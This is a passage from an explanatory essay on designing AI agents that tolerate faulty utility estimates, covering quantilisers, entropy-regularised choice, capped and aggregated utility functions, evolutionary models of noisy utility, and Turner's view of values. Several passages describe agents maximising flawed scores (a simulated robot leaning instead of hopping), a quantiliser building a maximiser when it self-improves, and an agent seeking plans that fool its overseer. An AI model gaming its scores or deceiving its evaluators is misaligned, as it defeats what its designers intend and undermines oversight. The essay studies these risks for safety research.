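| Perhaps far too high or far too low | Imitate |

The first row is close to the case of small, bounded errors, where a maximiser is safe because its chosen plan is worth at least its score minus c. In the second row, a quantiliser's average true utility is at least its average score minus k/q. If the gardeners' plans score half a point too high on average and q is 0.1, the quantiliser's plans score at most 5 points too high on average.

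In the third row, errors can cancel out under D but not among the quantiliser's choices. Suppose one plan in 1,000 scores 1,000 too high and another one in 1,000 scores 1,000 too low, so that the average error is 0. With q = 0.01, the top fraction includes all the overrated plans and none of the underrated ones. Overrated plans then make up a tenth of the quantiliser's choices, so the average score of those choices is 100 too high.

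Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what he wanted. In one, a one-legged robot got points for leaning forward when the aim was to hop forward without falling over. In every task, the agent that maximised the score got many points while doing the real task badly. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks, but a quantiliser clearly beat simple imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. In the other two, driving a car up a hill and playing pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

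The theory gave a guarantee for only one of the three tasks, Pinball, so the results don't match the theory closely. Carey's quantilisers were neural networks that learned, perhaps imperfectly, to imitate the best demonstrations. The errors also came from the choice of scoring rule, not from the hardware that computed the scores.

### Quantilising more than once

A cap that is adequate for one choice can be inadequate for a long series of choices. If the greenhouse program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting on a fault each night, the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 nights is 63%. An agent that imitates D would have only a 1% chance over the same period.

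Choices that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and D is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trading program quantilises each choice separately with q = 0.5, it makes each purchase or sale at most twice as likely as D does. But its million choices together could produce almost any program, including dangerous ones that D would practically never produce.

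To prevent this, the agent can quantilise once, over policies for the whole series. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for this in a standard model of repeated choice with a finite number of situations, and it is not fundamentally slower than ordinary maximisation. However, the agent then has only one allowance for the whole series, so it gains less. Suppose the program faces 1,000 independent nights, and each night's utility under D has a standard normal distribution. With q = 0.01 each night, it averages 2.67 a night. With q = 0.01 for the whole series, it gains about 2.67 × √1,000 ≈ 84 in total, or 0.084 a night.

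The designers also need a D they can trust. MIRI notes that quantilisers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, which could happen if small actions have large effects in the distant future. Under D the good and bad effects might cancel out, but the quantiliser could keep the bad effects without the good ones that offset them. Everitt and colleagues use a quantilising agent in their work on corrupted rewards. The designers set its threshold in advance, and the work leaves open whether an agent could adjust that threshold as it learns.

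### Entropy-regularised choice

Another way to add randomness is to reward the agent for it. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. If π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses option a, the entropy is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

An entropy-regularised agent maximises its expected score plus α times this entropy, where α is a positive number chosen by its designers. It therefore follows the Boltzmann rule, in which π(a) is proportional to exp(Û(a)/α). The agent usually takes options with high scores but sometimes takes others, and a larger α makes the probabilities of its options more even.

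Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this rule is the best response to a certain kind of error. Imagine an adversary who sees the agent's probabilities and then lowers the true utility of each of N options by d(a) below its score. He can also raise a utility, in which case d(a) is negative. With α = 1, we can limit him to changes for which

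Σ exp(d(a)) ≤ N

He wants to make the average reduction, Σ π(a)d(a), as large as possible. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that exp(d(a)) has to be proportional to π(a), and so d(a) = ln(N·π(a)). He takes most from the options that the agent chooses most often. The agent's expected utility after the change is then

Σ π(a)Û(a) − Σ π(a) ln(N·π(a)) = Σ π(a)Û(a) + H(π) − ln N

Since ln N doesn't depend on what the agent does, it gets the best worst case by maximising its expected score plus entropy.

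One of Eysenbach and Levine's examples has two options with utilities of 2 and 1. The entropy-regularised agent takes the better one 73% of the time. The worst the adversary can do is change both utilities to 1.62, so the agent gets 1.62 whichever it picks. A maximiser always takes the first option, and the adversary can lower that option's utility to almost 1.31. With no error, the maximiser gets 2 and the entropy-regularised agent averages 1.73.

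This protection is limited to small errors. The adversary can't lower any utility by more than ln N, which is 0.69 for two options and 13.8 for a million. (For other values of α, these limits grow in proportion to α.) A fault that adds a million to one score is far outside these limits. The Boltzmann rule multiplies that option's weight by e^1,000,000, so the agent picks it almost every time. A quantiliser uses only the order of the scores, so a false score of a billion does no more harm than any other false score that reaches the top fraction.

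The entropy-regularised agent also loses more when bad plans greatly outnumber good ones. If one plan is worth 10 and a million others are worth 0, then with α = 1 the agent picks the good plan only about 2% of the time, even if it computes every plan's utility correctly.

Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four simulated control tasks. Entropy-regularised and ordinary agents could both get a high reward, but only the entropy-regularised ones did well under the worst-case reward. This isn't surprising, because by the theorem those agents were maximising the worst-case reward.

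In a more informative test, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary agent always used the same route and nearly always hit the obstacle, while the entropy-regularised agent had learned many routes and often got round it. Because the obstacle changed the world, the test was closer to an error in belief than to one in utility. For such errors, Eysenbach and Levine proved only that an entropy-regularised agent maximises a lower bound on how well it does in the worst case, and only if it trains on a more pessimistic reward than the one it will receive. They also found that the benefit appears only when α is fairly large.

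### A utility function that fails safely

Designers can also have the agent maximise a different utility function. In a comment on jimrandomh's essay about utility functions with faulty parts, Wei Dai suggested giving an AI system an approximation to its true utility function that is less vulnerable to errors. He thought the essay was premature because we would first have to know the true function and how likely different errors are.

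Sometimes the safer function is just as accurate as the original. In the greenhouse, counting the points a plan earns ranks plans the same way as counting the points it loses, but makes a false zero almost harmless.

Limiting each part of the function can help even more. No bed can truly score more than 5, so the program can replace any higher bed score with 5. If a bit flip gives bed 12 a score of 1,048,580, the total is at most 5 points too high, so the program loses at most 5 points by choosing that plan. Limiting only the total to 100 would help much less, since the faulty plan would score 100 and probably still win. But limits on the parts don't help if the fault occurs when the program adds them up, or if nobody knows how large a part's true value can be.

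jimrandomh wanted more than limits. He proposed specifying every value several times from different angles and combining the results so that no single bug could cause a catastrophe. The greenhouse program might have one rule that scores the leaves, one that scores the soil temperature and one that predicts the harvest, and use the median of the three. Unlike three runs of the same rule on different chips, this also protects against a mistake in one of the rules.

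He also considered letting each moral rule veto a plan. If the rules vetoed every plan, the agent would shut down and leave the decision to a person. He rejected this because sometimes every option is objectionable and there is no time to ask. He thought an agent might instead add up its values as usual within a narrow range and, outside that range, use another method or call on people.

Will_Sawin replied that only a weighted sum respects the parts' own rankings of lotteries. Suppose the program scores a plan by its worst bed instead of the sum, so that one inflated bed score can't make a plan win. A small heater would save either bed 1 or bed 2, with equal chances, giving the saved bed a score of 4 and the other 0. A sheet of fleece would give each bed 1.5 for certain. The heater is better for each bed, with an expected score of 2 instead of 1.5. But the worst bed always scores 0 with the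 heater, so the program chooses the fleece.

The same problem arises for every method other than a weighted sum. Take any two outcomes x and y, and a third outcome z in which every part scores exactly halfway between its scores in x and y. Every part is then indifferent between z and a coin toss between x and y. If the whole function W is to respect this, it must also be indifferent:

W(z) = ½W(x) + ½W(y)

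If this holds for every x and y, W changes smoothly, and outcomes exist for all the combinations of scores we need, then W is a weighted sum of the parts plus a constant. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem of this kind in 1955.

jimrandomh accepted that disagreeing with the parts is a problem, but thought it less serious than letting one broken part take over. He had also conceded in the essay that only linear aggregation protects an agent from exploitation. Another commenter, endoself, replied that for this the agent has to add across possible futures, but not across people. An agent can combine beds or people in any way it likes and still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, provided it weights the resulting utilities by their probabilities and adds them up. The program that looks only at the worst bed does this, so nobody can exploit it for a guaranteed loss. But it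 has a new weakness, because a fault that gives one bed a false zero now determines a plan's whole score.

### Utility functions for imprecise brains

Economists have similarly asked which utility function would lead animals to the most successful choices if natural selection can produce only a coarse or noisy evaluator. In several models, a function that departs from fitness (the contribution to survival and reproduction) leads to better choices than one that copies it as closely as possible.

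The economist Arthur Robson published an early model in 2001. Suppose an animal repeatedly chooses between two foods drawn at random, and its brain can distinguish only N levels of utility. If the two foods fall on different levels, it picks the better one. If they fall on the same level, it picks at random and is wrong half the time. Let pᵢ be the probability that a food falls on level i. The chance of a wrong choice is then

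½(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

The probabilities add up to 1, so this is smallest when they are all equal to 1/N. Each level should therefore cover an equal share of the foods the animal meets, and utility should rise steeply where many foods have similar fitness values.

But some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a level covers a range of fitness of width w, over which foods have a roughly constant density f. Both foods fall in this range with probability (f·w)². Two random points in a range of width w are w/3 apart on average, and the animal picks the worse one half the time, so the level contributes an expected loss of

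(f·w)² · w/6 = f²w³/6

If there are n levels per unit of fitness, then w = 1/n, and the loss per unit of fitness is f²/(6n²). The animal has only N levels, and it should place them so that moving one from one region to another wouldn't reduce the total loss. Adding a level reduces the loss by an amount proportional to f²/n³, which must therefore be the same everywhere, so n should be proportional to f^(2/3).

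Under this rule, rare foods get more levels than they would if every level covered an equal share of foods. Suppose that 90% of foods have fitness values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the other 10% have values spread evenly between 10 and 100. With ten levels, the animal could place them like this:

| Position of the levels | Chance of picking the worse food | Average fitness lost |
|---|---|---|
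| Ten equal steps from 0 to 100 | 41% | 1.35 |
| Nine below 10 and one above | 5% | 0.17 |
| Seven below 10 and three above | 6% | 0.04 |

The second arrangement produces the fewest mistakes, but the third loses the least fitness because it avoids most of the mistakes between a food worth 20 and one worth 90. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, reached the same general conclusion in a model of how pleasure might evolve. The best utility function rises steeply where the animal often has to choose and where mistakes severely reduce its fitness.

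This function works well for choosing between foods of known value but poorly for choosing between gambles. Suppose seven levels cover values below 10 and three cover values above. A food worth 9 is then on level 7, while a coin toss between foods worth 0 and 100 gives level 1 or level 10, an average of 5.5. An animal that maximised its expected level would choose the food worth 9, even though the gamble is worth 50 on average.

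Luis Rayo and Gary Becker argued in 2007 that the function should also adapt. In their model, happiness can vary only within limits, and small differences in it are hard to perceive. Under these constraints, evolution favours happiness that measures success against a changing benchmark, such as what the individual or its peers have recently achieved. This causes a large evaluation error by the standard of fitness, since the same meal gives more pleasure after a famine than after a feast. But the error matters little if the individual compares only its current options and their values have all shifted together. Robson and Robalino (2025) review models of adaptive utility like these in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, together with evidence on how the human brain implements utility.

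An agent can also correct for noise as it perceives a gamble, instead of shrinking its scores after computing them. Steiner and Stewart (2016), in *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, model an agent whose perception of gambles is noisy but right on average. It overvalues the gambles it chooses, for the same reason as in the optimiser's curse. They found that the best perception is biased to correct for this, and that it gives too much weight to improbable events and too little to probable ones, as people do in experiments. Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Perception*, likewise found that the brain should sample improbable events more often than they occur, and that the best way to encode a lottery's rewards is an S-shaped function.

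In all these models, no perfectly accurate evaluator is available, and the best available one makes its errors where they do the least harm. But the models deal with noise and limited precision, so they don't show which function would best withstand a rare gross fault.

### A standard of choice and a way of choosing

As Schwarz stresses, expected-utility theory can serve as a standard for judging choices without being a procedure for making them. By this standard, the best procedure for a particular machine is the one whose choices have the highest expected value of U. In the table of quantilisers above, drawing at random from the top 1% of plans gives an average U of 2.56, while maximising over ten million plans gives an average of about −1,000. A designer who cares only about expected utility should therefore build an agent that doesn't maximise Û.

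A quantiliser might not remain one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds other agents. A related objection applies to satisficers, agents that accept any option above some minimum utility, since one way to reach the minimum is to build a maximiser. MIRI answers that a quantiliser will rarely build a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under D. If D gives it a probability of one in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will do it with a probability of at most one in 10,000 per choice. But the designers have to make sure that building a maximiser is that unlikely under D, including by methods they haven't thought of.

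Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that values need not be a function that an agent maximises. Someone who values sweets, he says, has thousands of small dispositions that push them towards sweets in particular situations, such as when they are hungry and see some. The person would still value sweets if a few of these dispositions were removed or changed. The dispositions only have to give the right result in enough of the situations the person gets into, not in every imaginable one.

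Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he has a reason to look for plans that fool her. Her judgement therefore has to be right about every plan he can think of. The other cares about working hard, and has no reason to look for plans that would fool his mother or himself. Turner expects agents that can think about their own thinking to avoid situations in which their values would fail. His example is a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes violently angry. While the man is elsewhere, he can see the danger and stay away.

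Turner accepts that such an agent can make mistakes. Someone in a bad mood, for example, might reject the best of three research projects. But Turner thinks such errors stay small because people don't search through enormous numbers of strange plans for the one that most excites them.

In Chantiel's example, a fault gives one possible world, W, an enormous score, and the agent scores as many worlds as it can. In Turner's rough sketch of an alternative, the agent starts with a plan to do nothing, considers five changes at a time, and accepts the first that seems to be an improvement. After 1,000 rounds it has scored about 5,000 plans. If one in a million plans triggers a fault, the chance that the agent has scored such a plan is 0.5%.

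Turner reports a common reply that the values must still withstand a powerful search, or the agent will exploit their flaws. His sketch gives this reply some support, because the agent keeps accepting changes whose predicted results score higher until it can't find a better one. After two million rounds it would have scored ten million plans and almost certainly come across a fault. So the protection comes from stopping early or from considering plans in which faults are rarer, not from calling the evaluator a value. The agent must also recognise a dangerous line of thought before following it. As in Nesov's argument about repairs, it can do this only while it is thinking about the danger in general terms and hasn't yet scored W.

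### Can a faulty agent reason about its own faults?

All these designs depend on an estimate of how the utility calculation fails. If the agent makes this estimate itself, the same faults may affect the estimate. The agent could check it, but that check might also be faulty, as might any further check.

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. It seems reasonable for her to become less confident. But if she is 99.5% sure of the diagnosis and knows exactly how sure she is, she can't coherently also believe there is a 5% chance that she is highly confident and wrong. That would mean a 5% chance that there is no embolism, and she has allowed only 0.5%.

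Once she lowers her confidence to 95%, her beliefs are coherent again, but it is unclear what could justify the change. According to the encyclopedia, she must either admit that she is unreliable and be incoherent, lower her confidence without admitting the reason for it, or ignore the evidence about herself.

An agent can avoid part of this puzzle by treating its computed utility as an instrument reading rather than as its opinion. A person can coherently believe that a thermometer shows 12 degrees and that the room is probably at 10. Likewise, the greenhouse program can compute a score of 83 for a plan and estimate that the plan is worth 79. The encyclopedia describes a similar approach to belief, in which people treat themselves as measuring instruments and try to match their confidence to their reliability. The regress returns one step later, however, because the estimate of 79 is also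 the output of a calculation.

Adding imperfect checks can still be worthwhile. Suppose each check catches 90% of the faults that reach it. If the checks fail independently, two let through one fault in 100 and three let through one in 1,000. But if one fault in 50 disables every check, at least one in 50 will get through no matter how many checks are added.

Some designs depend less than others on the utility calculation. A quantiliser is guaranteed to make bad plans at most 1/q times as likely as they are under D, even if every score is wrong or a flipped bit reverses all their signs. If the utilities of plans under D follow a standard normal distribution, a reversed quantiliser with q = 0.01 gets −2.67 on average, whereas a reversed maximiser that searches ten million plans gets −5.3. The guarantee depends on D, q and the part that makes the random draw, which is much simpler than a utility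 function and can be tested without knowing what any plan is worth.

The designers who choose D and q are fallible too, but they select for their own errors much less strongly than the agent would. Suppose a designer compares four equally good designs, and her estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, she will overestimate the design that looks best by about one standard deviation of those errors. An agent that compares ten million equally good plans, with errors of the same kind, will overestimate the plan that looks best by about 5.3 standard deviations.
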